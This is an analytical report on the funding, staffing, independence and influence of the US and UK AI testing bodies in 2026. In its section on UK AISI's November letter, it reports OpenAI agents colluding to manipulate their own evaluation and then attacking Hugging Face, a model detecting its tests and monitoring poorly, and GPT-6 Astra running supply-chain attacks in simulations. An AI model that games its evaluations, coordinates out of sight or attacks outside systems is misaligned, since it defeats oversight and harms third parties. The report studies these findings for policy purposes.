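The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The request is close to the cost of IFP's limited centre, but the White House prepared it before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

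Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the president wants. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, in a separate spending law. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and withdrew an amendment that would have raised it to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the bill stops at $20 million because a House rule limits how much new bills may authorise. Nobody in the debate seems to have argued that $20 million was enough. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI could use more resources, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the larger figure.

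By early December 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget. The Senate passed a stopgap spending bill in August (Miranda, 2026, *Senate clears spending measure, leaves other major bills unfinished*). Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's spending. The current one expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate and House disagree about science spending more generally. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, includes $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the testing body.

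The table compares these amounts, using the $454,000 per employee that follows from IFP's rates.

| Budget | Amount a year | Staff it would pay for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10m | 22 | Stopgap in force for 2027 |
| The same, with the loan | $15m | 33 | Loan period over |
| Obernolte's bill | $20m | 44 | Not law |
| IFP's limited centre | $26m | 57 | Proposal |
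| President's 2027 request | $27m | 59 | Congress undecided |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84m | 185 | Proposal |

The America First Policy Institute also wants $50–100 million a year, which means two think tanks and the bill's sponsor have similar figures. Only IFP has published a costing by task, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the amount than it looks. The America First Policy Institute describes the strategic work in more detail, proposing a "frontier analysis unit" inside CAISI that would receive confidential reports from companies, help decide what intelligence to collect, and report quarterly to senior national security officials on competition with other countries.

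The Commerce Department could find some money without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST can move about 70% of its main $1.1 billion research account between projects. Raising the testing body's funding from $10 million to the requested $27 million would take about 2% of that flexible money, leaving less for other NIST research. Other agencies could also pay for evaluations they need. That would help the testers more than the analysts, since an agency is unlikely to pay for work on a question it shares with several others.

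IFP also supports a bill, the EPIC Act, that would create a foundation to raise private money for NIST. Donations could pay for fellowships that the civil service can't easily offer. But some of the most likely donors are companies whose models the testing body evaluates, so the foundation would need to keep donors from choosing the fellows or their projects.

### The British budget

ABC News puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. ABC News uses the $10 million appropriation for the American budget, while Transformer appears to include the loan. The implied British budgets are similar, at about $80 million and just under $90 million a year. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, more than three times as many as CAISI.

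That is $800,000 to $900,000 per employee, far more than salaries would explain. UK AISI also pays for computing and outside research. If the US body spent its money the same way, $84 million would support about 100 people rather than 185. IFP's equipped centre would then resemble UK AISI today, which still leaves others to draft policy options.

The British government has since promised the institute an additional £120 million (about $160 million), according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. The announcement gives no period for the funding. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, and over five years £24 million. Either annual increase would be more than the entire US appropriation.

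The same package includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. Model tests can't replace this kind of economic research, which will cost more than the $10 million Congress gives the US body for all its work. HM Treasury lists this funding separately from UK AISI's, so ministers will still need someone to combine the two sets of findings.

IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending as a share of the government budget. This figure is a poor guide to what the US body needs, because testing Kimi K3 costs about the same for a large government as for a small one. The comparison of staff and tasks is more useful.

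### Pay and routes into government

The top salary for ordinary US civil servants was $195,200 in 2025. Bonuses can add up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the government's personnel office, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. Someone on the top salary can therefore normally receive at most $55,400 extra, about 28%. By comparison, the America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000.

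Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the US limit. Yet the institute has recruited around 100 people, many of whom gave up pay packages worth millions. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Higher US pay would help, but the British example suggests that a secure budget and interesting access also attract people. Economists and intelligence analysts may be easier to recruit than AI engineers because fewer of them have offers from AI companies.

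Through 2028, the federal personnel office lets agencies hire for technical AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates. Agencies can also make "excepted service" appointments, which are largely free of the normal hiring procedures. Some posts for senior scientists pay above the ordinary limit. These rules help agencies choose between candidates faster, but they don't increase the number of candidates.

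Obernolte's bill would allow at most 15 special appointments of "critical technical experts". That is generous for a centre of 28 people but would cover less than a tenth of the staff in IFP's equipped version. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too. The word "technical" could also hamper strategic work, because a cautious personnel officer might decide it excludes an economist or a China specialist.

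Secondments suit these people better. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres, and the two employers can share the cost. Other agencies can also lend staff, sometimes without charge. A Treasury economist on loan for a year would bring knowledge of banks and useful contacts. But the lending agency may want its best people back in a crisis, when the testing body needs them most. IFP considers loans and secondments useful stopgaps that could not sustain even the limited centre.

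Testing bodies can also recruit through fellowships. The US Tech Force, which the personnel office announced in December 2025, places cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in agencies for one or two years. It attracted over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that many people are willing to work for the government temporarily. But the agencies pay the fellows' full salaries, so a body with $10 million can afford only a few.

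### Staff who come from AI companies

People who have worked at frontier companies know things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as how long a training run takes and which published results researchers there believe. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But former employees may own shares in the companies they assess, or hope to return to them. An analyst who owns Anthropic shares would gain or lose money from advice on whether to restrict Anthropic's models.

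US rules generally require such employees to sell most of their shares in technology companies. This removes the clearest conflict of interest but can be very expensive for the employee. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, seemed likely to reach $900 billion. A researcher who expects even a small part of such a gain has a strong reason to stay in industry.

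The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs, starting with a trial at the Pentagon. The experts would not lose income, but their conflicts of interest would be worse. A current OpenAI employee should not see Google DeepMind's confidential training figures or help decide which company leads. Part-time posts would work better for experts with no stake in the result, such as a university biologist who checks whether a model's laboratory advice makes sense.

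Permanent staff who come from the companies should at least sell their shares. They should also stay out of decisions that affect a former employer for a year or two, though they can still explain how its models work. In a team of eight, these recusals are manageable if the former company staff come from different companies, but difficult if the only person who understands training methods used to work for the company affected by the decision.

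### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, and press reports attributed his removal at least partly to that connection. His case shows that people who leave AI companies for government can face a political risk as well as a financial cost. Selling their shares doesn't remove that risk, because it comes from their past employment.

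Chris Fall replaced him and resigned on 20 July, after about three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason, and the post had reportedly always been temporary. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while continuing to run NIST. ABC News reported that in early November the body still had no permanent director and that other staff had also left.

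CAISI continued testing models through the changes in leadership. It published its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, within weeks of Burns's removal, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 three days after Fall resigned. Engineers who already have a finished benchmark can do much of the work of testing a new model without a director.

Long-term analysis suffers more because someone has to keep asking the same question. A half-yearly estimate of the US-China gap produces four results in two years. If a new director changes the tests after the second estimate, it is hard to tell whether later results differ because the gap changed or because the tests did. Similarly, a forecaster who makes ten one-year forecasts annually needs three years to build a record of 20 results, and few people on short appointments will stay that long.

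Frequent changes of leadership also make it harder to obtain information and recruit. A company's research chief may speak frankly to a director after a year of meetings, but will probably be more cautious with a new one. An acting head who also runs NIST has less time for those meetings. Candidates who would have to sell valuable shares want to know who will lead the body and whether it will keep its current work. An interim appointment can still provide some continuity. In Britain, Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025 and was still there the following May.

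Some turnover is unavoidable, because Kratsios and others expect to recruit people for "tours of duty" rather than careers. The body can limit the damage by recording each forecast with its reasons, rerunning a few old tests whenever it introduces new ones, and appointing a career deputy who stays when directors leave. It can also stagger terms so that the team doesn't lose all its experience at once. With eight analysts on two-year terms, for example, four could arrive each year and learn from the four who had already served a year why their predecessors chose a particular test or distrusted a particular figure.

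## Getting findings to decision-makers and staying independent

Even an experienced team has little effect unless its results reach decision-makers in time and unaltered. Here, a testing body counts as independent if leaders can reject its advice but can't change its measurements or choose which ones the public sees. A body that works closely with leaders can still meet this standard, but with more difficulty.

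### Five routes to a decision

Findings can reach a decision by five main routes, and a testing body may use several at once.

| Route | Strength | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone can use it and check it | Attackers can read it, and officials may not |
| Private briefing | Quick and frank, can cover company secrets | Outsiders can't tell whether officials ignored it |
| Classified assessment | Can include intelligence and attack methods | Few people can use it or spot its errors |
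| Seat in the room | Testers can correct mistakes before the decision | Testers may soften results to keep the seat |
| Staff who also advise leaders | Constant access and personal trust | Depends on one person, mixes evidence with opinion |

Imagine a new model breaks into a simulated power company's network in three attempts out of ten. In a public report, the testers can give the score and describe the network, so that other researchers can check the result and power companies can prepare. In a private briefing, they can also tell the energy minister which commercial product the model attacked, before its maker has fixed the flaw. A classified assessment can add what intelligence agencies know about foreign governments' interest in that product, but most of the engineers who would have to repair the network are not cleared to read it.

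Having testers in meetings with decision-makers helps most when someone misreads a result. If an official thinks the model could shut down 30% of the country's power stations, a tester can explain at once that the model succeeded in 30% of its attempts on a single simulated network. But testers who attend every week learn which results annoy their colleagues, and they may begin to present those results more gently.

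Someone who works at the testing body and also advises the prime minister can report findings without waiting for a meeting. However, the prime minister may not notice when the adviser stops reporting test results and starts giving an opinion, and the testing body loses this direct access when the adviser leaves.

Public reports can reach leaders indirectly. METR had disclosed that Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment of the company. On 30 November the MP Liam Byrne raised the removal with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. If METR had told only the government, Byrne probably would not have known about the removal.

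### CAISI and the Mythos and Fable decisions

By early summer 2026, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role in these decisions, although it belongs to the department that formally blocked the Anthropic models.

CAISI had some access to the process. Its then head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the restricted model could do. His office seems to have run its own tests on the model days before it went offline, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the president's former AI czar David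 Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick appears to have had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

CAISI had test results and took part in technical meetings, but still seems to have had little influence. Its role in those meetings evidently did not extend to the meeting where officials made the decision. This account comes from press reports and unnamed sources, so officials may have relied on CAISI's results more than reporters could see.

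Transformer also compares the documents that companies publish when they release new models. The documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found less, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

### From the publication halt to the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI was also becoming less visible to the public. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. The administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A week before the report, Executive Order 14409 had assigned classified cyber testing to other agencies.

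On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the two White House officials responsible for science and cyber policy (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing and accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

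Budd, a senator from the president's own party, defended publication more as a way to keep the American lead than as a safety measure. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. It had also found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI and UK AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about six weeks after the news of the halt. CAISI also published assessments of GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. All three models are Chinese, so the administration may have exempted foreign models. It may instead have approved each report separately or relaxed the order. Budd had asked for exceptions of this kind, but nothing public shows that his letter caused them. UK AISI's involvement may also have helped get the Kimi K3 report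 published, since the institute could probably have released its own results without CAISI.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. By then, OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give more money and support to the body, which tests OpenAI's models.

In early October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal AI policy and report directly to him and Wiles. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, its four leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

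None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Classified assessments can readily reach the force through Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. CAISSI's unclassified findings have no such route and may reach the force only if a member asks for them. Kupor could also help, because his office sets the hiring rules that limit CAISSI.

On 8 November ABC News carried a report that a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The report relies on two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. Their account is consistent with the October news that senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the new force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

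If the line to the White House is informal, a telephone call may be enough to delay a report, and Congress would have no document to ask for. A written rule could let the White House comment on a draft but leave the director to decide what the report says and when to publish it.

### Secrecy and central control

Some findings should stay secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Testers may also find flaws that no one has fixed yet, or learn how a company trains its models.

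There is also a case for central control. When the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and CAISSI all study the same models, somebody has to reconcile their results before the president acts on them. Some people told ABC News that moving the testers closer to Trump could give them more prominence and perhaps more money. The claim about prominence has some support, since CAISI was outside the president's circle and played only a small part in the Mythos decision. More money is only a hope so far, since the president's budget request came before the new reporting line.

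Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But withholding results can mislead people even if every published report is accurate. Suppose CAISI runs 20 evaluations and finds serious problems in five (25%). If officials withhold three of those five, the public sees 17 evaluations, two of them with serious problems (about 12%).

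The public also loses useful knowledge. Hickok points out that even cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure may not learn how the government rates a model. The executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In comparable fields, such as drug approval and car safety, the government publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify American models, and that lack of trust would make the models harder to sell abroad.

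Most of this conflict disappears if the government publishes the scores but not the attack methods. An attacker gains a great deal from a working attack but little from learning that a model completed one attempt in ten. Criminals can already find out which downloadable models are good at hacking by trying them. The Kimi K3 report gave scores, the number of steps completed and the limits of the tests without explaining how to repeat the attack.

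A reasonable rule would require the director to publish the score, the kind of test and the test's limits within 30 days. Attack methods, the NSA's thresholds and company secrets would stay confidential. The White House could ask for a longer delay, but only in writing and with a copy to the congressional committees. This would let the testers work closely with the White House without giving it control over the public record.

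### Jade Leung's two roles

For much of 2026 Britain relied on one person, Jade Leung, as both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. At the end of September she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister in due course.

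Leung had helped build the institute's research programme, so she could explain to the prime minister how far to trust a result. In Transformer's view, such links are part of the reason UK AISI appears to have more influence than its US counterpart, although neither can regulate. UK AISI also works with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyberattacks.

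But her government work went well beyond safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones across the country. An adviser who both promotes AI investment and reports on AI's dangers may give sound advice on both, but outsiders can't easily tell whether one job affects the other. The government announced her change of role on 23 September, the day after UK AISI missed out on early access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models, and this timing also exposed the weakness of relying on one person.

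Advisers can also go on to work for AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford's case concerns ARIA, not UK AISI, but any adviser who sees confidential test results could later work for a company that would want them. A fixed waiting period before such moves would reduce the risk.

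### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November, UK AISI used a more formal route when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is mainly about the use of AI to build better AI. Researchers would call this recursive self-improvement if it ran without any human involvement.

Burnham read two passages to the parliamentary committee the next day. In the first, the directors told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result, though how far this would go was highly uncertain. In the second, they said they believed, again with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In both passages, the directors described a risk and how sure the institute was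 about it, without recommending a policy.

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, summarises the evidence in the letter. Much of it comes from the companies:

- Each OpenAI researcher directs, on average, almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of these research tasks, which take several hours each, without human help.
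- Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision. In February the figure was below 1%.
- METR, using internal company data, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

The OpenAI figures imply that agent work per researcher rose about twelvefold, from four hours to nearly 48. This measures how much work researchers hand over, not how much they achieve, since agents may spend many of those hours on failed experiments. METR's much smaller estimate, a doubling, is more relevant to policy.

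The letter also gives evidence about how well companies control their AI agents. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people there review only about one in every 2,000 activity records that an automated monitor flags. In July, around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

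A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is a problem for testing bodies in general. In UK AISI's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. The same model also did poorly as a monitor of another model. It missed 19% of known rule violations, and letting it also read the other model's written reasoning raised that to 51%.

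The letter also covers cyberattacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports UK AISI's earlier finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself doubled every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five, so a ministry that planned its defences around the older figure would underestimate task length after a year by about half.

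UK AISI published a primer for general readers alongside the letter. The *Technical primer* notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also describes what developers could do and what evidence would help governments keep track. Publishing a separate primer meant the institute could keep its letter to the prime minister brief and still explain the subject carefully.

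### What Burnham did, and why

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that humans must always remain in control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also proposed four principles for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: people should be able to control AI systems, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

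The letter and the announcement are clearly linked. Burnham quoted the letter, his office said it had briefed him on the growing risks, and he told the committee that his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute". But he named other sources in the same answer, including the AI companies and other leaders.

Several of those influences came before the letter:

- In September Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.
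- About two weeks before the hearing, a parliamentary report on AI safety had set out many of the same principles, according to Byrne.
- On 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told the committee that some people in the industry had called for intervention.
- A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The NCSC also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

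*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) places the warning after the attack on the department. That timing could explain why Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences the same day. It explains less well why he concentrated on AI that builds AI, the main subject of the letter.

Governments rarely design a Cabinet committee overnight, so the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) probably did not cause the announcement by itself. The Prime Minister's Office published its press notice online at 15:14 and the letter about ten minutes later, so it had evidently planned to release them together. The letter may have served partly as public evidence for a decision Burnham had already made.

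UK AISI could still have influenced that decision earlier. Burnham's office mentions his conversations with the institute "over recent days", and private briefings may have mattered more than the letter. Dated drafts of the announcement could help show how much influence the institute had. It mainly supplied support if a draft from before those conversations already included the Cabinet committee and the four principles, and its influence was probably larger if they were added afterwards.

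It is also too early to say what the announcement will achieve. A Cabinet committee can move money and settle disputes between ministries, but by early December this one had published no results. Barker notes that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, his timetable could change dramatically.

### Doubts about UK AISI's role

Some observers asked in autumn 2026 whether the institute still suited its task. Taylor (2026) raised the question directly in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published on 23 October in The House, Parliament's magazine. Taylor wrote that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but treads a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, so they may become more cautious if its findings start to support binding rules.

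Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, raised a similar concern in November. They consider UK AISI highly effective so far, but think its reliance on testing models before release has become risky. The institute regained access 17 days after the news of the White House request, and can no longer take that access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on AI developers, such as helping British firms that check AI systems, setting requirements for tests of AI in critical infrastructure, and studying how to trace the actions of AI agents.

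Such work would make the institute more useful if it lost access again, but it would not replace what early access provides. The November letter relied heavily on companies' internal figures, which work with British testing firms would not have produced. Helping those firms could also create a new conflict of interest. The government thinks Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If the institute's job included helping that industry grow, it might hesitate to report that the firms' tests are poor.

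Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff. Given that limit, the research on tracing agents looks more valuable for national strategy than building up an industry, because governments will need that research whether or not companies cooperate. The institute could leave promoting British firms to another part of government.

### Tests of success

Outsiders can't attend the briefings, but they can use public information to check whether decisions can be traced to findings, whether warnings come in time, how forecasts compare with outcomes, and whether the body publishes unwelcome results.

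| Test | US body | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions traceable to a finding | Weak in the Mythos case | Strong for cyber advice, partial for Burnham's announcement |
| Warnings in time | Four days for Kimi K3 | The same four days, too early to judge on self-improving AI |
| Forecasts scored | Capability gaps describe the present | One range held up, one expectation failed |
| Unwelcome results published | Some before June 2026, hard to judge since | Yes about companies and itself, unproven about ministers |

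Tracing a decision to a test result means finding a document that cites the result, checking that the result came first, and asking whether officials would have acted differently without it. Britain's clearest example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs with its cyber safeguards off. A day after UK AISI's report was published, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC had told organisations to reassess their resilience.

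Even with 12 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the true success rate above about 73%, so the NCSC had a firm basis for its advice. But advice costs the government little, so a stronger sign of success would be a ministry spending money or changing a contract because of the result.

An outsider can judge whether a warning came in time by comparing the notice it gave with the time people need to act. The Kimi K3 report appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the parameters, while organisations typically take about three months to patch flaws that attackers exploit. The warning helped defenders choose priorities, but few could finish repairs in time. Both bodies share that result. UK AISI's letter came after the sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks, although the institute had published warnings about AI's cyber abilities earlier in the year. Nobody can yet say whether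 the warning about self-improving AI came early enough.

Scoring forecasts requires a number and a date. UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports. That expectation was wrong, but it is too vague to show how wrong. Suppose the institute had given a 20% chance that a model would solve the network by December. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

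Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score would be (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.04, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Only the average over many forecasts is informative.

UK AISI's July estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months did better. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on one measure after just under five months. But the institute hadn't presented its range as a forecast of when that would happen, so this is only modest evidence of forecasting skill. The US body estimates how far behind Chinese models are now. It could make its estimates testable by adding, for example, a probability that the gap will be under six months on a given date.

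UK AISI has published some results that companies would dislike. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain 29.2% of the time, inventing false identities and adding malicious code to open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The news appeared on 29 September, while the institute was still waiting for early access to OpenAI's newest models. UK AISI has also published a report on its own security failure.

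A harder test of independence would be publishing a result that embarrasses its own ministers, such as a finding that an AI service a British ministry already uses is unsafe. The November letter wasn't such a test, because it supported a policy that Burnham wanted to announce.

The US body passed a version of this test in May 2026, when it reported that DeepSeek's model was usually cheaper than a comparable American one. Since the halt, outsiders have had no good way to apply the test to the body's work on American models, because they don't know which evaluations it has completed.

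Both bodies could solve that problem with a public register. They would list each evaluation when it begins, under a code name if the model is secret, and later record whether they published, delayed or withheld the result. If a register showed 12 evaluations and three withheld results, all three about American models, Congress could ask to see those results in private.
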